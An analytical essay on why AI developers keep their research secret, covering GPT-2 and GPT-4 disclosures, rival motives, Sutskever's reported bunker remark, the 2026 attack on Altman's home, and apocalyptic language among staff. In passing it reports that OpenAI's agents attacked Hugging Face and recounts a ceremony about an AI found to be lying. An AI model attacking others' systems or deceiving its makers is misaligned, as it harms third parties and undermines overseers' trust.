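OpenAI first used the clause in February 2019, for its language model GPT-2. It published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam or abuse. It mentioned that some malicious actors online were political, but did not name a foreign government.

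OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It then released larger versions in stages and shared the biggest with selected partners before publishing it. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its partners had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. People surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version, and OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

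The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. OpenAI reported that the start-up Hugging Face and a group of university and nonprofit researchers also held back large models that year. Their choices make it harder to dismiss the fear of misuse as a cover story.

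In *Our principles* (2026), Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release its technology gradually. GPT-2 was a poor guide to later models, but OpenAI handled it unusually well. It said what it was withholding and why, reviewed the decision in public, and ended the restriction after nine months.

OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 in March 2023. The 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's exam results, weaknesses and risks. It gives no further details about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI said it would tell some outside parties more, so that they could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

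Even the report's most useful scientific result omits how much computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4. OpenAI showed that it could predict GPT-4's final error from much smaller training runs, using the formula L(C) = aC^b + c. Here C is the computing power used for training, L is the model's average error in predicting text, and c is the error that would remain however much computing power the company added. The chart sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, so readers can see only how the error fell as relative computing power increased.

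Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy "as the competitive side", although he expected that to change. He also said of OpenAI's original openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." That is an odd description of a policy he had privately called temporary in 2016, though he may have changed his mind about how long it should last.

Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was hiding its training data for fear of copyright lawsuits. Sutskever answered that training data was a form of technology, which the company kept private for much the same reasons as the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

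### Foreign threats in OpenAI's internal arguments

The public documents on GPT-2 and GPT-4 do not give foreign governments as a reason for withholding information. In *Empire of AI*, however, Hao reports that OpenAI's leaders often discussed such governments internally, and that China, Russia and North Korea came up repeatedly in arguments for keeping research closed. She also reports the saying that the secret of OpenAI's work would fit "on a grain of rice".

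If the secret was small enough to fit on a grain of rice, locking up the weights would not protect it, and the company would have to limit what people said. But an idea that short is also easy for competitors to guess. The secret was probably scale, the idea that the same kind of model keeps improving as developers add data and computing power. OpenAI researchers published detailed evidence for this in a January 2020 paper on scaling laws. After that, secrecy could protect only the engineering, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together and which data to choose. Those details are valuable, but they are too extensive to state briefly.

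Hao also describes a document setting out Altman's vision for the company, in which he warned that OpenAI would fail at its mission if an authoritarian government built AGI first and misused it. The warning supports secrecy, since published research helps every government that can read it, but it also supports moving faster, whether or not the company publishes.

Some non-American employees objected to this talk of foreign enemies, and they had good grounds. The argument assumes that AGI is safe in American hands, which people from other countries have less reason to take for granted, and it can make foreign colleagues look like potential spies. It also fits poorly with a mission to benefit all of humanity. But someone can reject the idea that America is always the safer owner and still accept that the Chinese or North Korean government might use AGI for repression.

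The talk about China was probably at least partly sincere. Musk had warned his co-founders about China in a 2017 email that he had no reason to expect the public to read. But the argument that unites employees against a foreign enemy also discourages them from asking who else the company is withholding information from.

### Safe Superintelligence, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Sutskever has taken secrecy much further at Safe Superintelligence. At the launch he said the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and it would do nothing else until then. With no product on sale, customers and independent researchers had nothing to test. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the company discouraged employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocked radio signals before entering the office.

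Those habits would make equal sense for a company worried about Chinese intelligence, one worried about recruiters from Meta, or one whose unpublished ideas were its only asset. In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever about one such idea, and Sutskever replied that researchers could no longer discuss every idea in machine learning freely. In the same interview, he partly retreated from his original plan, saying he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually because people need to see a powerful system to understand it.

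The evidence about Google DeepMind points more clearly to competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its review of research papers and could delay "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. One anonymous employee said the company had also blocked research in which Google's Gemini models compared badly with competitors' models. Fear of espionage cannot explain that, since a foreign government gains little from learning that Gemini is worse than another model. The same employee said Google DeepMind had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI.

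Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Sutskever gave a similar reason in 2016. Withholding this research also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. In April 2026, Anthropic publicized the hacking ability of Mythos Preview but limited access to the model. This fits a fear of misuse better than a wish to hide the capability from foreign governments, since a company with that wish would be unlikely to announce it. Limiting access meant software makers could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

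### Four explanations and what they predict

Developers give several reasons for secrecy at once, and most disclosures would help spies, criminals and competitors alike. Asking what a company would still share if each reason were its main motive makes the reasons easier to tell apart.

| Main motive | What the company would withhold | From whom | What it would still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of foreign states | Weights, training methods and research ideas | Everyone outside a trusted circle | Safety and security problems, with its directors and home government |
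| Fear of misuse | Dangerous models and the means to reproduce them | The public, until defenses are ready | Evidence of the danger, and early access for defenders |
| Commercial rivalry | Anything a competitor could copy, dangerous or not | Competitors, and therefore the public | Impressive results, and whatever competitors already know |
| Avoidance of scrutiny | Mistakes, broken rules and legal risks | Directors, regulators, courts and journalists | Whatever is flattering or legally required |

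Fear of foreign states is least convincing as an explanation for secrecy when the information concerns safety procedures. Farrow and Marantz report that in December 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. An employee told another director that Microsoft had launched an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety check. Altman had not mentioned this during hours of briefings. A company afraid of spies might keep technical details even from its directors, but that fear would give it no reason to hide a missed safety review from them.

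OpenAI's weak security also suggests that foreign theft was not the main reason for its secrecy. Aschenbrenner called the company's security egregiously insufficient at a time when it was already publishing very little about its models. Withholding research is easy, whereas protecting it from an intelligence service is expensive and slows the work. Leaders who mainly feared foreign theft would likely have put more effort into security. One insider told Jeremie and Edouard Harris about a crackdown on staff suspected of talking to the US government, which is also hard to explain by fear of foreign spies, because that government could help developers guard against them.

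Foreign competition can also be an argument for openness. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of a strong model, and Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August OpenAI published the weights of two models, and Altman presented the release as a way to have people build on American technology and democratic values. In 2023 Sutskever had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

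**Fear of misuse** explains the staged release of GPT-2 and the limits on Mythos. In both cases the developer named the danger and gave some outsiders early access. Misuse is a less convincing reason for the secrecy around GPT-4, which OpenAI sold to the public while refusing to state its size. A criminal with access to a capable model can use it to write malicious software without knowing what data it was trained on. Knowing the model's size and training method would help someone build a similar one, so misuse is still relevant, but few people who can afford to build one are criminals.

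Commercial rivalry explains more of the secrecy than any other reason. OpenAI cited it in the GPT-4 report, and Sutskever ranked it above safety. In *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, Sascha Brodsky also links the decline in dataset sharing to fiercer commercial competition. Hao points to another cause in the same article: the datasets had become too large for companies to document thoroughly. Rivalry also explains why secrecy has sometimes loosened. OpenAI resumed publishing weights once a competitor was giving good ones away, but kept its best models closed.

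Commercial motives cannot explain all of OpenAI's secrecy, because some of what it withheld had no commercial value. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticize the company. A promise not to steal trade secrets would have been enough to keep technical knowledge from competitors. Altman said he was embarrassed by the equity provision, and OpenAI released former employees from it. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could deter staff from taking concerns to regulators.

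**Avoidance of scrutiny** could explain these agreements and the incomplete briefings to the board. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes an article adapted from Hao's book, adds that directors had found Altman "had not been forthcoming" on a range of issues, including a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board rules. These accounts come largely from people who wanted him gone, and a chief executive can leave something out through haste or a dislike of conflict. The Vox report is stronger evidence because it is based on OpenAI's own documents and the company changed the policy.

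In September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still had not published the terms that define the powers of its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. It also complained that OpenAI had not said whether the committee knew about earlier failures before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Publishing the committee's powers would not help a competitor train a model or a foreign agency steal one. Lawyers may have advised silence during an investigation, but that would explain only the missing account of the attack.

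Other evidence suggests that OpenAI does not simply avoid oversight. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays to two model releases and had met no resistance. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack in July, and its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes how it manages risk. The submission is mostly a general account of procedures, which is useful for checking what the company says it does but shows little about how well the procedures work.

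Competition best explains why developers keep secret how they build their models, and fear of misuse best explains why they limit who can use a few of them. Avoidance of scrutiny explains fewer cases, but these are the most troubling because they involve the people responsible for catching mistakes. Fear of foreign states probably made insiders more comfortable with a policy they had commercial reasons to adopt anyway. If a future developer kept its work from competitors and the public but told its own government everything, that would be much better evidence that the foreign threat was driving its secrecy.

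### The cases for and against secrecy

The best defense of secrecy is that a developer can publish a withheld method later but cannot take back a dangerous one it has already published. This matters more as models improve, and it holds even if most fears turn out like the one about GPT-2. Even a company with mixed motives may be right to withhold instructions for building a system that nobody knows how to control.

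Developers that keep secrets could also let outside auditors inspect their training data and safety tests under a duty of confidentiality, much as financial auditors see accounts that competitors do not. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for limiting what it said about GPT-4. But she thought companies should not make such decisions alone and wanted independent third parties to have a larger role.

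The most serious criticism is that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claims that justify it. The developer decides what is dangerous, keeps the evidence private and benefits commercially from the decision. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a company that makes tools for exploring data, compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car. He would not trust one that had not been trained in snow, and a buyer who knows nothing about the training cannot tell where the car will fail.

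Outsiders have found problems in open data that its makers missed. Brodsky describes how Stanford University researchers audited LAION-5B, a public collection of images, and found thousands of cases of known or suspected child sexual abuse material. Developers had already used the collection to train commercial image generators. Openness had also let the material circulate freely for years, but outsiders could not have audited a private collection in the same way.

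Secrecy also makes test results harder to judge. If exam questions appear in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a well-known set of tests, in GPT-4's training data, and dropped those results from its report. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but nobody outside the company could have noticed the problem without access to the training data.

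Laws that require disclosure help only partly, because a company can respond by promising less. California's SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for SB 53 that is narrower than its existing Preparedness Framework. For example, the new framework mostly covers models released to the public, while the older one also covers models used internally. OpenAI has therefore made the fewest enforceable promises about the models outsiders know least about, though it could argue that a legal document should contain only what the law requires.

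Officials who first hear about a dangerous internal model from a leak or an accident will have little time to study it and little reason to trust the company's explanation. They are then more likely to issue a blunt order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. A developer that wants to stay independent may therefore be safer telling its own government more than it tells the public.

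## The bunker remark and the protection of researchers

Securing servers and withholding papers does not protect a developer's researchers. If a few of them carry much of its most valuable knowledge in their heads, a government that wants the technology could try to threaten or abduct them. The best-known sign that an insider worried about this is a remark about a bunker that Ilya Sutskever made to new colleagues at OpenAI in the summer of 2023.

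### What the witnesses reported

Karen Hao reported the remark in The Atlantic in May 2025, and Slashdot reproduces a long extract. Sutskever was laying out a plan to a group of new researchers when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever answered. He added that "it's going to be optional whether you want to get into the bunker".

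Hao attributes the exchange to the researcher who interrupted, whom she does not name. Two other sources told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, but she does not place either of them at the meeting, so their accounts do not confirm the exchange itself. The researcher was recalling a conversation, so the exact words may be a little off. Still, three people remembered the same odd idea, which is fairly good evidence that Sutskever had it.

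The evidence for Sutskever's reason is weaker. Between the two halves of his answer, Hao writes that AGI would surely become "an object of intense desire for governments globally" and that the core scientists would need protection. She does not put these sentences in quotation marks. Given their position, she is probably paraphrasing what the researcher remembered Sutskever saying, but they could also be her own explanation or the researcher's guess. Only these sentences connect the bunker to governments. Even if they are accurate, they don't show which governments Sutskever had in mind, or whether he expected them to steal the technology, abduct its makers or take over the company.

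The word "rapture" comes from the researcher, who told Hao that a group of people, "Ilya being one of them", believed that building AGI would cause one. In Christian teaching, the rapture is when God takes believers up to heaven. Hao does not quote Sutskever using the word or present a rapture as the reason for the bunker. The researcher's account is better evidence of the religious language that circulated among OpenAI staff than of the bunker's purpose.

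### How the story changed in retelling

News sites soon combined the bunker with the rapture, although believers hope for the rapture and have no reason to hide from it. NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan for AGI Apocalypse Revealed* (2025) described a shelter against an end-of-the-world "rapture" that AGI would set off. Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence* also described researchers sheltering from a rapture, and VICE portrayed Sutskever as preparing for Judgment Day. None of them mentioned governments. Their readers would conclude that Sutskever feared AGI itself, whereas the only reason for the bunker in Hao's account is what states might do to get hold of AGI.

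Retellings also increased the number of witnesses. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, wrote that the two further sources had been present for the exchange. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, attributed the remark about optional entry to "people present at the time". They kept the point about governments but presented Hao's narration as Sutskever's reasoning. By March 2026, Intelligibberish (2026) had put part of that narration in quotation marks and described it as what Sutskever believed.

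Some details appear to be invented. Biblioteca Cibeles' *Doomsday bunker and AGI “rapture”* turned the bunker into a fallout shelter and set the meeting on a "sweltering summer morning". All these articles derive from the same passage by Hao, so they are not independent evidence.

### Whether anyone planned or built one

No site, budget, design or contractor for an OpenAI bunker is publicly known, though VICE ended its article by remarking that Sutskever would always have his bunker.

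Real shelters usually leave more evidence. Fortune (2024) summarizes a Wired investigation of the compound that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was building in Hawaii. Wired put the cost at roughly $270 million and described an underground shelter of more than 5,000 square feet, with its own energy and food supplies and what looked like a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg acknowledged the shelter but compared it to a basement. OpenAI might have hidden a shelter better, but nobody has reported that it pursued the idea, or that Safe Superintelligence did after Sutskever left OpenAI.

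Sutskever is not known to have confirmed, denied or explained the remark. Neither he nor OpenAI replied when Hetzner and Ivanova asked for comment outside normal working hours. Windows Central wrote that he declined to comment but did not say who had asked him. He testified for about an hour in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, according to Askhoma's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, but much of that testimony concerned Altman's dismissal. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) likewise reports his complaints about Altman's conduct.

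### What a bunker could have been for

States have targeted scientists before. In 1945 the Allies detained ten leading German nuclear researchers and held them for about six months at Farm Hall, an English country house. The next year Soviet forces moved more than 2,000 German specialists to the Soviet Union, most of them against their will. In June 2025 Israel killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists, several of them at home. There is no publicly known case of a state abducting or killing an AI researcher, but these precedents give the worry in Hao's account some basis.

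Sutskever could have meant an actual underground shelter, a guarded research site like Los Alamos, or a refuge where staff could wait out unrest after AGI appeared. Each would protect against different dangers. He could also have been joking or trying to impress new colleagues.

| Danger | Underground shelter | Guarded research site | Refuge from unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnap | Helps while people stay inside | Helps a good deal | Helps if the location stays secret |
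| Coercion by a foreign state | Helps little, since relatives remain exposed | Helps somewhat, but relatives remain exposed | Helps little |
| Seizure by the home state | Does not help | Does not help, and may make seizure easier | Does not help |
| War | Helps against blast and fallout | Helps little, since the site would be a target | Helps if it is far from any target |
| A hostile AI | Helps briefly at most | Does not help | Helps briefly at most |

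All three are useless against the home government. Officials with a court order can wait outside or cut off the power. They would also mainly want the model weights and the data centers, which would not be in the bunker. A bunker also could not protect researchers from the restrictions that states have placed on them, such as the Chinese travel limits.

The usual objection is that a bunker would not protect anyone from AGI itself, because an AI able to defeat humanity could dig the researchers out or wait until their supplies ran out. The reply is that a shelter might still help briefly at the start, when the main danger would be how people and governments reacted.

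Sutskever's reported wording supports that reply. He spoke of building the bunker before OpenAI would "release" AGI, so he seems to have imagined the company still controlling its system and choosing the release date. That timing fits a threat from a government, which might well act just before a release it feared. An AI that had turned on its makers would not wait for the release.

A guarded research site is the interpretation of the bunker that best fits the reason in Hao's narration. "Once we all get into the bunker" sounds like the start of an instruction about what to do there, but the researcher interrupted, and nobody has reported the rest of the sentence. At Los Alamos, the army fenced in the scientists and censored their mail, and General Groves asked the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, not to fly. The desert bunker in Altman's reported warning would have been a similar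 place.

Sutskever said that entering the bunker would be optional, but a site meant to protect secrets cannot leave people who know them living outside, where a foreign agent could reach them. The site would also need a data center or a connection to one elsewhere. Even Los Alamos failed to keep its secrets, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working there, passed them to the Soviet Union. A company that wanted protection comparable to that of Los Alamos would probably need its home government's help, as it would for the highest level of model security.

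A literal shelter or a refuge from unrest is easier to reconcile with optional entry, since staff could decide for themselves whether to sit out a dangerous few weeks. But governments would still want AGI afterward, so researchers who came out would be as exposed as before. A refuge makes more sense if Sutskever expected a short crisis, such as riots or a war between states trying to stop one another.

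The remark about optional entry also sounds like dry humor, and telling new colleagues that the world's governments will want them is flattering. Sutskever's frequent mentions of the bunker are weak evidence against this reading, because people repeat their jokes. The best evidence that he was serious is that the researcher who heard the remark evidently believed he was. Hao found many insiders sincere, and says in Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao* that they expect to create something like an AI god, but someone who believes that can still joke about it.

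Sutskever was most likely speaking half-seriously about a real worry, with no specific building in mind. Unless he clarifies what he meant, the remark is modest evidence that an important insider thought governments would want AGI badly enough to endanger the people who made it, but it does not show that he expected nationalization.

### Altman's own preparations

Altman's survival preparations are much better documented than Sutskever's bunker, because Altman has described them himself. SFist (2016) quotes a New Yorker profile in which he discussed them with people from the start-up Shyp. He owned guns, gold, antibiotics, water, batteries, Israeli military gas masks, and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. He could also fly to a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the California coast. In a pandemic, his fallback was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to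 Thiel's house in New Zealand.

The dangers Altman named were a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI, and nuclear war over scarce resources. He thought the virus had become a real possibility after a Dutch laboratory made a bird flu highly contagious. Unsurprisingly, he did not mention governments wanting his technology, since OpenAI was less than a year old and had little that a government would want. Fortune (2023) lists his "doomsday prepping" as a hobby, alongside racing cars. Most of his supplies would suit any survivalist and offer no obvious protection against a hostile AI.

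Altman was more guarded when the comedian Theo Von asked him about bunkers on Von's podcast, in an episode they recorded at OpenAI's headquarters (Fortune, 2025). According to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again’*, Altman said he has underground concrete basements with heavy reinforcement, but nothing "I would call a bunker". The article links the basements to a fear of war. Even if they amount to a bunker, they are a rich man's private precaution, whereas Hao's account of Sutskever concerns a shelter for a company's scientists, who would need it because of their work.

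### The attack on Altman's home

So far, the violence has come from individuals. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. According to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, he had allegedly smashed the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

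Prosecutors charged the suspect with trying to murder Altman and a security guard, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. Henrys's *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown* reports that he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and called for crimes against AI executives and investors. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted, and federal authorities are treating it as domestic terrorism.

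His lawyer gave a different account at a hearing in July. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both accounts may be true, since a psychotic person can still plan an attack and choose a target for ideological reasons.

Police also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is slim evidence of a conspiracy, and nothing about it points to a foreign state.

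Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside the house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm, a much lesser accusation than attempted murder. OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, so the shooting is weak evidence of a campaign against Altman. Platformer also describes a clearer case of political violence a few days before the firebombing. Someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "no data centers".

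Guards, cameras and private addresses do more against attackers like these than a bunker would, because executives have to go home and appear in public. Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker.

The attack also shows how much developers depend on their home government for physical safety. City police arrested the suspect, the FBI searched his home in Texas, and federal and state prosecutors both brought charges. According to ABC7 San Francisco, prosecutors say he carried a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives. Sutskever's bunker was meant to protect scientists, whom a government might want for their knowledge, while the people on that list were in danger because they publicly represented AI.

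## Apocalyptic and messianic language among staff

The firebombing suspect's document warned of extinction, and staff at AI developers have used language nearly as strong for a decade in emails, at parties and in recruiting pitches. Whether it is about death or paradise, much of this language assumes that AGI will change everything at once. Many people who expect governments to want AGI start from the same assumption.

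### Two ways of talking about AGI

Apocalyptic framing means speaking of AGI as a single event that ends the present order, whether the speaker expects paradise or extinction to follow. Messianic framing means speaking of a person or company as chosen or obliged to bring humanity safely through that event. The two often go together, but someone who believes that AGI would end the world and that nobody should build it may use only the apocalyptic framing.

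A sober estimate of catastrophic risk gives a probability and a time frame, and ideally explains how the harm would happen. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That number is horrifying, but people can debate it, and it does not imply that extinction would be sudden or that Anthropic must be the one to prevent it.

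The technology industry has produced one clear case of religious belief in the ordinary sense, which involves something like worship. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. He closed it after a few years. No AI developer is known to have anything comparable.

### What OpenAI's founders and staff said

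The earliest good evidence comes from emails that OpenAI published in December 2024. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that within as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI could set the conditions under which AGI was born.

Two months later the founders were negotiating over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. Musk proposed a board of about 12 people, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world", and said he would be comfortable with no less than a quarter of the influence. On September 20 Sutskever replied on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator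 if he chose. Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw.

This email is the best evidence that OpenAI's founders sincerely saw AGI in apocalyptic terms, because they were writing privately and had a deal to lose. Sutskever and Brockman thought AGI might give one person absolute power, and they wanted nobody, including an ally, to be in a position to take it, which is the opposite of a messianic conclusion. They also admitted that they had avoided thinking about what success would mean because doing so seemed hubristic. OpenAI released the email to use against Musk, but in it Sutskever and Brockman also expressed doubts about Altman, asking him whether AGI was really his main motivation.

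OpenAI's early recruiting pitch was openly messianic. Sutskever told Farrow and Marantz that it was "You're going to save the world." OpenAI needed a pitch like that because programmers took large pay cuts to join, and Google had offered Sutskever $6 million a year. The pitch shows what the founders thought would persuade researchers, which may differ from what they believed, but Sutskever's decision to turn down Google's offer is some evidence that he believed it.

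The later evidence is more theatrical and depends on people's memories. At OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!", as Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023. They also reported, citing two people familiar with the event, that he had burned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI at a retreat for the company's leaders that year. Hao's book adds that he described the effigy as an AI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good but then discovered was lying, and said the company had a duty to destroy it. The ceremony dramatized a serious concern, since safety researchers treat deception by AI as a technical problem.

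The researcher who told Hao that some colleagues expected "Literally, a rapture" was describing other people's beliefs and evidently found them strange, so the remark is better evidence of how the believers looked to a skeptic than of what they believed. People around Sutskever gave Hao a less colorful and probably more accurate description. In the extract on Slashdot, they recall him in 2023 as "more excited and afraid than ever before".

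Hao found both hope and fear among other insiders. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she remembers a researcher whose eyes widened as he said that once AGI arrived, "game over. Everything becomes perfect." She has also described interviewing people whose voices shook when they talked about AGI. A former employee told Farrow and Marantz that Sutskever warned a company-wide meeting, in cruder language, that within a few years almost everyone there would have to work on safety or they would all be in terrible trouble.

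### How a warning became a slogan

According to Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever originally used "Feel the AGI" to warn his colleagues about the risks. After Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, it became a cheerful slogan about a future of abundance. When the reporters toured OpenAI's headquarters more than two years later, long after Sutskever had left, they saw it on plaques, brochures and merchandise.

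This account is slightly too simple, because people chanting the slogan at a holiday party were probably not just warning one another. Sutskever seems to have meant both that AGI was close and that its closeness should worry people. The slogan then lost its association with worry as many of the most worried people left the company. Whether the phrase is evidence of fervent belief therefore depends on when it was said, and its use on a company brochure is about as weak a sign of belief as any other corporate motto.

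Altman's language also became more cheerful. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman machine could wipe out humanity through indifference while pursuing some other goal. By 2023, according to *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he was dismissing as "so naive" his youthful fear that AI would colonize the universe and leave humans with only the solar system. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) reproduces his later remark that his favorite picture of the future was Sutskever's hope that AGI would treat humanity "like a loving parent". That hope sounds more like traditional religion than most of the warnings of catastrophe do.

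### Anthropic and the language of 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei criticized AI company leaders who describe the world after AGI as if they had to bring it about single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to view practical technological goals in religious terms.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei made the same complaint about pessimists. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He argued that prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

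Amodei does not always follow his own advice. In the same essay he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that will test humanity, and imagines the same trial taking place on thousands of worlds. Continuations' *Machina deus* finds a deep longing to submit to a higher power beneath the numbers and footnotes of his earlier essay. But unlike most prophets, Amodei allows that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects and that the dangers may never appear. He also writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. That leaves little room for the idea of a chosen company, but it also gives him a convenient justification for running an AI company.

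In September 2026 several insiders used very strong language without claiming any special role for their employers. According to Axios, Jacob Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A former OpenAI executive used more mystical language, telling Farrow and Marantz that the company's data centers were portals for "summoning aliens".

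Altman has criticized messianic framing too. After the attack on his home in April, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic, a reference to *The Lord of the Rings*, that makes people do crazy things. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports his explanation that he was comparing the ring to the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, not to AGI itself. That philosophy fits the founders' negotiations in 2017 well, since he also wanted to be chief executive then.

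Some of the religious vocabulary comes from interviewers. On the podcast Interesting Times, the columnist Ross Douthat introduced the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse". Kokotajlo thanked him for the introduction, adding "I suppose".

### Hao's quasi-religion thesis

Hao argues that quasi-religious movements have formed around AGI in Silicon Valley. As she tells it, most scientists looked down on the term when OpenAI adopted it, so the company attracted a small group of self-declared believers. She says no scientific evidence shows that anyone can build AGI, which makes their conviction pure belief. She divides them into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity. Both groups think AGI is possible and near, and conclude that they must control it themselves.

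Her best evidence comes from asking believers for details. She asked the wide-eyed researcher how AGI would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but thought it might help the middle class. He then suggested cash payments but couldn't say who would make them. The doomers told her that human intelligence is entirely computational, so enough data and computing power must eventually reproduce it. They expected machines to improve much faster than people because machines could communicate with one another perfectly.

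A 2013 post on Altman's blog gives Hao some support. In it, he quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that starting a company seemed to be the best way to build one. He was writing about start-ups in general, two years before OpenAI existed. The post suggests that he admired devotion and had thought about how to create it, but it is weak evidence of whether he later shared that devotion.

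Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a similar comparison before OpenAI existed. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argued that popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, believers feel alienated from a corrupt world and expect a perfect one to replace it, where they will live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to escape their bodies by copying their minds into machines. Geraci mainly wanted to explain where these ideas came from and what they achieved, including prestige and funding for research, and he did not present the resemblance as a refutation of them.

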